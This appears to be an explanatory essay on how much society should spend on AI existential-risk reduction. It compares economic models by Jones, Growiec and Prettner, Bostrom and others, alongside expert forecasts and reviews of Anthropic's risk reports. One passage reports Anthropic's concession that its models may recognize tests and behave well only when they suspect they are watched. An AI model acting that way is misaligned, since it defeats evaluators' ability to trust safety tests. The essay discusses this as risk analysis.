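| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the last row, the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present population. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Including that generation nearly doubles the best amount to spend, even though it is tiny compared with Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

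Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

### When is it best to spend nothing?

The person should spend nothing if even the first dollar produces less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones derives an approximate test for this:

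1. At baseline, half of the 1% risk can be removed, or 0.5%.
2. Ten years from now, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left to live. After discounting, those years are worth about 120 years of consumption today. Removing the whole 0.5% is therefore worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of consumption.
3. A year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and the spending continues for ten years. Jones multiplies these two numbers to measure the overall effectiveness of spending: 0.5 × 10 = 5.
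4. If the product of steps 2 and 3 is below 1, the best amount is zero. At baseline it is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile.

With an initial risk of 0.1%, step 2 gives 0.06 instead of 0.6. The product is then 0.3, so the person should spend nothing. The cutoff is a risk of about 0.33% under the approximate test and about 0.24% when the model is solved exactly. In this model, the person should spend nothing on a risk below the cutoff, rather than a small amount.

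### Ten years of benefits and one year of costs

Jones's baseline result conflicts with the value of a statistical life he starts from. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. Yet optimal spending in the model is more than a year and a half's GDP over the decade.

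The same conflict appears in his introduction, where Jones calculates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk entirely. He spreads this over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5–10% of income a year. The model's figure of 15.8% a year is higher, although that spending removes only a third of the risk.

The cause appears to be the factor of ten in step 3. The model multiplies the effect of one year's spending by ten because the spending continues for ten years, but it includes only one year's cost. If we include all ten years of cost, the product in step 4 falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend at baseline is zero.

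Correcting this has the same effect as making the initial risk ten times smaller. Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP would then apply to a 10% risk instead of a 1% risk, and his 8.3% to a 5% risk. A selfish person should spend only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Most of the simulated runs would give zero spending, since none of the risks in the main simulation exceeds 2%.

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even with the correction, someone who accepts those estimates can justify spending a large share of GDP for selfish reasons. But at a 1% risk, the figure Jones emphasizes, concern for future people makes more difference than his results suggest. With the correction, a selfish person spends nothing, while someone who also values one future generation spends about 5% of GDP a year.

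### How does the risk respond to spending?

The corrected result still depends on Jones's formula for how spending reduces risk, which is a guess. The formula doesn't make early spending especially effective, and at baseline the first $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points. AI safety spending would have to lower it by 0.0015 points to pass Shulman and Thornley's cautious test, and would lower it by 0.01 points on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. Jones's assumptions and Greaves and MacAskill's differ by a factor of almost 100 on how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk.

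If the best projects are funded first, some spending can be worthwhile even when spending 15% of GDP would be absurd. The simple rule allows for this because it assumes that the same percentage increase in spending always cuts the risk by the same percentage, so the first dollars reduce the risk the most. Its answer of 1.8% also has to be spread over the decade, or 0.18% a year. For the US, this is still about $56 billion a year.

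In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the figure of 0.01 for effectiveness. He also doubted that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposed safety measures affect both. He put total investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP at the time, so Jones's baseline would have meant spending about 16 times as much on AI safety as on AI itself.

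The size of the risk is uncertain too. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A reader who doubts this can enter a lower risk, but the best amount of spending drops to zero when the risk is below a cutoff, so a modest change in the estimate can determine whether any spending is justified.

### Is Covid a good comparison?

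Jones supports his large spending estimates with a comparison to Covid-19. During the pandemic, the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as high.

Jones says that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Losing 4% of GDP once is also much cheaper than losing it every year for a decade. And the comparison sets the loss against the 1.3 million Americans who died of Covid despite it, rather than the deaths it prevented.

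In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) points to another difference between Covid and AI risk. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and governments could give the vaccines they paid for to their own citizens first, but a country that prevents human extinction can't keep the benefits for itself. Willingness to pay for protection against Covid may therefore be a poor guide to willingness to pay for AI safety.

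### Does the VSL apply when everyone dies?

Jones applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to a risk of everyone dying at once, which is about 100 times larger than the individual risks the VSL is usually estimated from.

People can't keep paying in proportion as a risk grows, because they run out of money. Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk already exceeds the average American's annual income. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

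Posner worried that the VSL might instead be too high for very small risks, because people might ask for nothing in return for bearing a truly minuscule one. But *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal and economic treatment of a possible end of the world, argues that the value of a life doesn't depend on how likely the person is to lose it. At its standard figure of $5 million per life, the deaths of six billion people would be a loss of $30 quadrillion. Posner's worry matters more for asteroids than for AI, since few people would call a 1% chance of dying from AI minuscule.

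A harder question is whether extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. For a purely selfish person, it makes no difference whether other people die too. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show this in *The Paradox of Doom* with a simple model in which a person faces a yearly chance *m* of dying alone and a yearly chance *M* of dying in an extinction. A selfish person adds the two together when deciding how much to plan for the future. So Jones can consistently use the VSL in his main calculation, which assumes a selfish person.

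For people who care about their descendants, having children gives some protection against their own death, because the family continues, but nothing protects a family against extinction. In Growiec and Prettner's model, if births replace deaths, the family's discount rate depends only on *M*. The ordinary VSL probably understates how bad extinction is for these people.

Growiec and Prettner also find an effect that works against spending. A higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient because their future is less certain, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it. This effect is small at Jones's figures, because a 1% risk over ten years adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the annual discount rate. A 10% risk over the same period would add about one percentage point.

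Chevalier tests the assumption against what governments spend. She estimates that the US has spent about $3 billion on asteroid defense, which lowered the risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. If that spending was only just worthwhile, it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that would match Jones's ten-year horizon. Public opposition doesn't explain the low figure, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey said that NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense.

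Chevalier suggests people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries may also hope others will pay. Each of these would lower spending, so we can't conclude from her estimate that the VSL is too high for extinction. But the estimate shows that governments don't currently act as Jones's model implies they should, even for a danger that scientists understand much better than AI.

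### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026) report even larger numbers from a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first posted in March 2025. They ask what share of consumption a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would give up every year, forever, to turn a risky AI takeover into a safe and prosperous one. They conclude that the planner would give up at least 10%, even under what they call low estimates of the risk.

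Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction immediately and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. The spending justified in this case depends on how fast the economy grows under AI and how heavily the planner discounts the future. It is lowest, at 12% of consumption, with 5% growth and a 5% discount rate. It rises to 25% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, and to 98% with 40% growth and a 0.2% discount rate.

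The planner adds up well-being over an infinite future, including that of future generations, so the result can't support the present-people argument on its own. It isn't strongly longtermist either, because the discount rate limits how much later generations matter. At a 5% discount rate, the first 50 years receive about 92% of the total weight, compared with about 10% at 0.2%. The 12% figure therefore depends mostly on people who are alive now or will be born soon. A version that counted only people alive today might give a similar answer, but Growiec and Prettner don't calculate that.

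The risk in this case is also higher than they suggest. They associate the case with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose estimate they list as below 0.01%. But the calculation assumes that AI has already taken over, and the combined chance of extinction is then about 2%. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover is very unlikely, so someone who agreed with him would pay much less than 12% today.

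Growiec and Prettner's 12% is the most their planner would pay to eliminate the risk completely, which no available measure can do. Jones instead asks how much to spend when spending removes only part of the risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be true, but the conclusion also requires evidence that additional spending would reduce the risk.

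### Models from 2026

Gilson (2026) reported in a January article for Stanford's business school that Jones still recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on AI risk. Jones said he couldn't give an exact number, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now." In his 2025 slides, he had called about $100 billion, about a third of the $310 billion, straightforward to justify.

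He also said that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others. His model leaves this out because one representative person makes every decision. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes the outcome safer or more dangerous depends on market size. So the effect of a safety budget may depend on who receives it.

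Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures safety spending in computing power instead of GDP. In the main scenario, an AI company uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. At full speed, the company builds AI far better than top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, could lower that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Customers would receive about 11.5% less service over those 18 months.

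In this scenario, one company's customers bear the cost of removing a third or more of the risk, while removing a third in Jones's baseline requires spending 15.8% of GDP a year. Most of the difference comes from what each economist assumes about safety research. Gan describes the probabilities as judgments about a scenario, not estimates. Gan's model can compare ways of paying for safety, but it puts no value on the lives saved, so a regulator would still need something like the VSL to decide how much service customers should give up.

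## How reliable are the estimates of the risk and of what spending achieves?

Jones, Gan, and Growiec and Prettner reach very different spending figures largely because they assume different values for the chance of a catastrophe and for how much a given effort lowers it. The present-people argument depends on both values, and most of the evidence about them is expert judgment.

### What do experts and forecasters estimate?

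The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May 19 to June 10, 2026, is the most recent survey to estimate the risk of mass death from AI. It is part of a long-running panel, which at its launch had over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 1,400 members of the public, according to a summary of the project.

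The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
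|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this kind could leave 90% of humanity alive, so the same experts' estimates for extinction should be lower. But 10% of humanity is about 800 million people, so even the slow scenario's 1% chance by 2050 means at least eight million expected deaths.

The answers depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a similarly broad definition when they surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that the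 experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the survey counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold this opinion about policy without thinking extinction likely.

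Older surveys asked about extinction more directly. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the institute. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports their estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more.

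The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that go beyond AI. More discussion may therefore not resolve these disagreements.

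The medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some could have been thinking of a takeover that killed few people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the viewpoint of people who already fear AI doom. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that every respondent answered two related questions and that all four wordings gave similar results.

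*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when other researchers used an open-ended question, extinction didn't make the top ten concerns, and only 3% of respondents worried about it most. The two results are compatible because someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

### Does the record of past forecasts help?

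In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one, found by its AI agents, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its panel gave only a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040.

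This is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight and to be cautious about the superforecasters' low figures for extinction, since they may have assumed that AI would improve slowly. But all the forecasts Todd scored are about what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much money it makes. Someone could predict benchmark scores accurately without knowing whether a superintelligent system would kill anyone. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

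Safety assessments of existing models provide a different kind of evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers don't want. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because they judged that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

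METR had much more access to internal data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

These reviews are good evidence that last summer's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they don't give a probability for the coming decades. If the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, it could rise as they improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

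### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these extinction estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works here:

- **Past cases.** Insurers predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. Nothing comparable exists for human extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines.
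- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts. Nobody has a similar theory of technological progress and governance.
- **Judgment.** A forecaster can ask people to trust a guess because of a good track record. But success at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction.

They add that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave an answer below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the other was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

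Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Todd's results suggest one reason forecasters might underestimate the danger.

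The lack of data doesn't favor a low estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. They do, but that doesn't answer the point about rare events. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger objection. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and the reader asked how anyone can be confident about what increases that risk if nobody can estimate it.

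The philosopher Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. As the terms are usually used, a gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk because the possible results and their probabilities are known, while someone facing uncertainty lacks some of that knowledge. Grossi argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of AI doom. Option uncertainty is, roughly, not knowing what an action would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is not knowing whether the list of possible situations is complete. A government that funds AI safety faces both, since it doesn't know what the research will achieve and may not have thought of every way AI could go wrong.

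This uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the danger smaller. Grossi discusses a model in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should give disaster a higher probability than it first seems, because the layers are related. For example, if two safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if anything that defeats one also defeats the other.

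### How high does the risk have to be?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for a Georgetown University research center, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence for these estimates. Lohn also notes that policymakers can ask for something other than a probability, such as the break-even analysis that some agencies already use. They would then need to judge only whether the risk is high enough for a measure to be worth its cost.

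On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of AI spending must lower the risk over ten years by about 0.0015 percentage points. How hard this is depends on how much risk there is to remove. The table takes the 2022 tournament's estimates for extinction by 2100 and spreads them evenly over the period:

| Extinction risk by 2100 | Risk per decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
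|---|---|---|
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.05% | 3% |
| 0.25% (lower quartile of AI experts) | 0.03% | 5% |

The highest estimate in the table is 48 times the lowest, but a $10 billion program that removed 5% of the risk would pass a cost-benefit test at either estimate. A government therefore doesn't need to know which of these groups is right before it funds the program.

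The US does need to know which estimate is right before it does something much more expensive. To be worth its cost, a $1 trillion measure would have to lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points. That is 10% of the risk on the highest estimate and 40% on the median AI expert's. On the superforecasters' median estimate, the measure wouldn't be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism therefore does most damage to the case for drastic measures, which are also the ones they object to most.

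Their criticism can also undermine the cheaper program if the true risk is far below every estimate in the table. If the risk by 2100 is below about one in 8,000, the $10 billion would not be justified on these figures even if it eliminated the risk. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that the danger is negligible and a 10% chance that the superforecasters' median is right. The average risk is then 0.038%, about three times the cutoff, so the program would have to remove almost a third of it to be justified. A skeptic who isn't certain that AI is safe could still doubt that a research program would reduce the risk that much.

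The corrected version of Jones's model has a much higher cutoff, a ten-year risk of about 2.4%, which is higher than every ten-year figure in the table. But Jones also assumes that early spending achieves far less, and a break-even test can't settle a disagreement about effectiveness.

### Can precaution replace a probability?

The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause extinction, even without an agreed estimate of the risk. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law. The principle holds that when harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention.

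They note that experts generally agree the risk is above zero. If that were enough to trigger the precautionary principle, it would apply to almost any new technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because precautions are dangerous too. Stopping AI research, for instance, might prevent the discovery of a vaccine. He has also defended a narrower version, under which a government may reasonably pay to avoid a catastrophic worst outcome when nobody can say how likely it is, if the price isn't too high.

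This version supports research, testing and other fairly cheap measures, but gives less guidance about a long pause. If one country paused and a less careful rival built superintelligence first, the worst outcome might be the same as if the country had not paused.

### What does safety work achieve?

Nobody has measured how much any safety measure lowers the chance of extinction, so the available figures are judgments or come from models.

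A forecast of the danger doesn't show how much good prevention does. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if everyone were sure humanity would deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but that wouldn't make deflecting asteroids pointless. Similarly, some of the experts in the 2026 survey gave low estimates partly because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

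The commenter also thought it was hard to say what extra spending on AI safety adds. A country can estimate what its carbon emissions would be without any climate policy, but no AI company would skip safety work entirely, because customers want systems that follow instructions. We can still use probabilities to compare two specific policies, so the commenter went too far in concluding that they are useless here.

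The Forecasting Research Institute made a comparison of this kind in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028. It also asked how that chance would change if AI models gained certain abilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain protections. The difference between a respondent's answers with and without a protection is an estimate of the protection's effect. That estimate is still only a judgment, and Shulman and Thornley's global catastrophe would kill at least 50,000 times as many people.

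The 2026 survey contains a rough estimate of what slower progress might achieve. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is eight percentage points lower in the slow scenario than in the rapid one. But a policy that slowed AI down might not reduce the risk by that much. Progress in the slow scenario might be slow because AI is harder to build than people expect, which could make it safer in ways that a law would not.

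In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants to slow the improvement of AI models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic later delayed training its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modeled the effect of this delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

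Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. A 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would delay it by about two months. All these figures are very uncertain.

They also measure time, and converting time into a reduction in risk requires another assumption. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how quickly research on controlling AI would reduce the danger and how delay would affect other existential risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point. A delay of two and a half days would then lower it by about 0.007 points, more than four times the reduction that Shulman and Thornley's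 $10 billion has to achieve. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and if only a long delay helps, a few days may achieve nothing.

### Could safety work make things worse?

Making AI systems more obedient also makes them more useful, which can bring in money and speed up development. Safety tests can give false confidence. Anthropic concedes in its report that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, in which case a model might behave well only when it suspects it is being watched. Slowing development also carries risks, because if chips keep improving while companies stop training larger models, progress could be unusually sudden when training resumes.

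Even a fairly small chance of harm changes the break-even calculation. Suppose a $10 billion program either lowers the risk by 0.01 points, as Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply, or raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.006 points if the program is 80% likely to help, which is well above break-even, but only 0.001 points if it is 55% likely to help, which is below it. To break even, the program must be at least 58% likely to help. That seems reasonable to expect of well-chosen research, but it is less obvious for a policy that restricts some developers and leaves their rivals free to continue.

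### Which of these doubts affect the future-value argument?

The future-value argument multiplies the same two quantities by a much larger number of lives, so it can still hold when the estimates of those quantities are much further off. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, $10 billion of AI spending would do more good than bednets if it lowered extinction risk by 0.0000025 percentage points, which is 1/600 of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley's test requires. If an estimate of a program's effectiveness were a hundred times too high, the present-people argument for the program could fail while the future-value argument still held.

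A larger future doesn't strengthen the case for a program if we don't know whether the program raises or lowers extinction risk. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake, and if it is more likely to raise the risk, its expected harm grows with the number of future lives.

The surveys also don't quite measure the risk to humanity's long-term future, which the future-value argument depends on. An AI-caused disaster that killed 10% of humanity would be terrible for people alive today, but survivors could rebuild, so the 2026 figures overstate the long-term risk from disasters of this kind. They may also leave out the danger of an AI system taking permanent control without killing many people, which matters greatly to longtermists.

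## Does concern for people alive today favor delaying advanced AI or hastening it?

Someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to want AI to be safe and to want it soon. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), mostly from old age and disease. Advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. A pause in AI development would delay that benefit, but safety research doesn't have to, so concern for people alive today can support a large safety budget and still count against slowing AI down.

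### What does a year of delay cost?

A simple break-even calculation shows how much a delay has to achieve:

- 170,000 deaths a day × 365 days = 62 million deaths a year
- 62 million ÷ 8 billion people ≈ 0.8%

If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to the deaths of about 0.8% of the people alive today. To save as many lives as are lost, the delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. That is more than 500 times the 0.0015-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI program needs to pass their cautious test.

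By this measure, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 15 months. In "Astronomical Waste", where Bostrom counted future generations, the same reduction was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

How long a delay can be worthwhile depends on the estimated risk. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Even if a delay removed this risk completely, it would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than six months. The limit rises to just under four years at the AI experts' median estimate of 3%, and to about 15 years at their upper quartile of 12%.

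The break-even point is lower if AI would save fewer people or add fewer years to their lives. If it would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay has to lower the risk by only 0.4 points. If AI would give the people who die in a typical year ten more years each, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, the figure is roughly 0.2 points. Even if cures take 20 years to develop after AI arrives, delaying AI by a year still delays them by a year, unless they would have come without it.

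Barnett reasons similarly. He would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments fit the break-even calculation, since the benefit of the one-year delay is about 13 times the harm, while the harm of the ten-year delay is about eight times the benefit. He says nearly a billion people would die during the ten years, though at 170,000 deaths a day the total is about 620 million.

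His support for faster AI therefore depends on two factual beliefs, that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly lower the risk. He supports the second by pointing out that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This history is good evidence about the everyday faults of AI systems, but weaker evidence about an accident that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the next version.

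Barnett also argues that the danger and the benefits come together, since an AI system able to wipe out humanity could do a great deal for medicine. One reader suggested speeding up specialized medical AI while slowing general systems, and Jones lists a focus on narrow AI for uses such as medical research as a possible way to reduce the risk. Barnett doubts that this would be enough. He points out that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose AI agents to help more because they could speed up all of those industries.

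### How much risk is a richer or longer life worth?

Jones's work shows how one person can favor both large safety budgets and risky technology. Before calculating how much to spend on AI safety, he asked how much extinction risk people should accept for AI's benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper published in a journal the following year, starts with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

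He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Using the AI for another year raises consumption by 10%, while the 1% risk of extinction brings an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6%, so people should go on using it. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss is then also 10%.

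When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. But economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster. They measure how fast it falls with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If the coefficient is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, and if it is 3, after about two and a half years, at 2%.

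The result for log utility is also sensitive to the assumed level of risk. If the AI has a 2% chance each year of killing everyone, the expected loss is 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never use it.

Jones then considers a single gamble. AI either kills everyone immediately or raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year for good, and it may also halve the death rate. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

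| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone justifies little risk in the lower two rows because it can improve a year of life only up to a limit. If risk aversion is 2, even infinite consumption makes a year only one sixth better than it is for the average American today. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and that limit doesn't apply to extra years. Death from cancer and death in an extinction are equally bad for the individuals in Jones's model, as they are for the selfish person in Growiec and Prettner's.

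These figures don't depend on valuing future generations. Jones's formula includes people not yet born, but it gives the same answers if we leave them out and discount the future by 1% a year. Giving the future more weight can even raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate enough, a population that would gain unlimited wealth and a halved death rate should accept a risk of about 90%, because longer lives also mean a larger population in every later century. This assumes that nobody would ever halve the death rate without AI, which is hard to believe over such a long period.

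The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, as Jones acknowledges. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After a correction to the code in August 2025, pausing came out as the best choice in some cases.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die before long without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe.

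He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of *x*, launching raises life expectancy when:

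(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. This is still far above most estimates of the risk, so even a modest medical advance would make launching better than never launching. But few people propose never launching, and the choice between launching now and after a short delay is much closer.

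### When is the best time to launch?

In the next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than the chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed.

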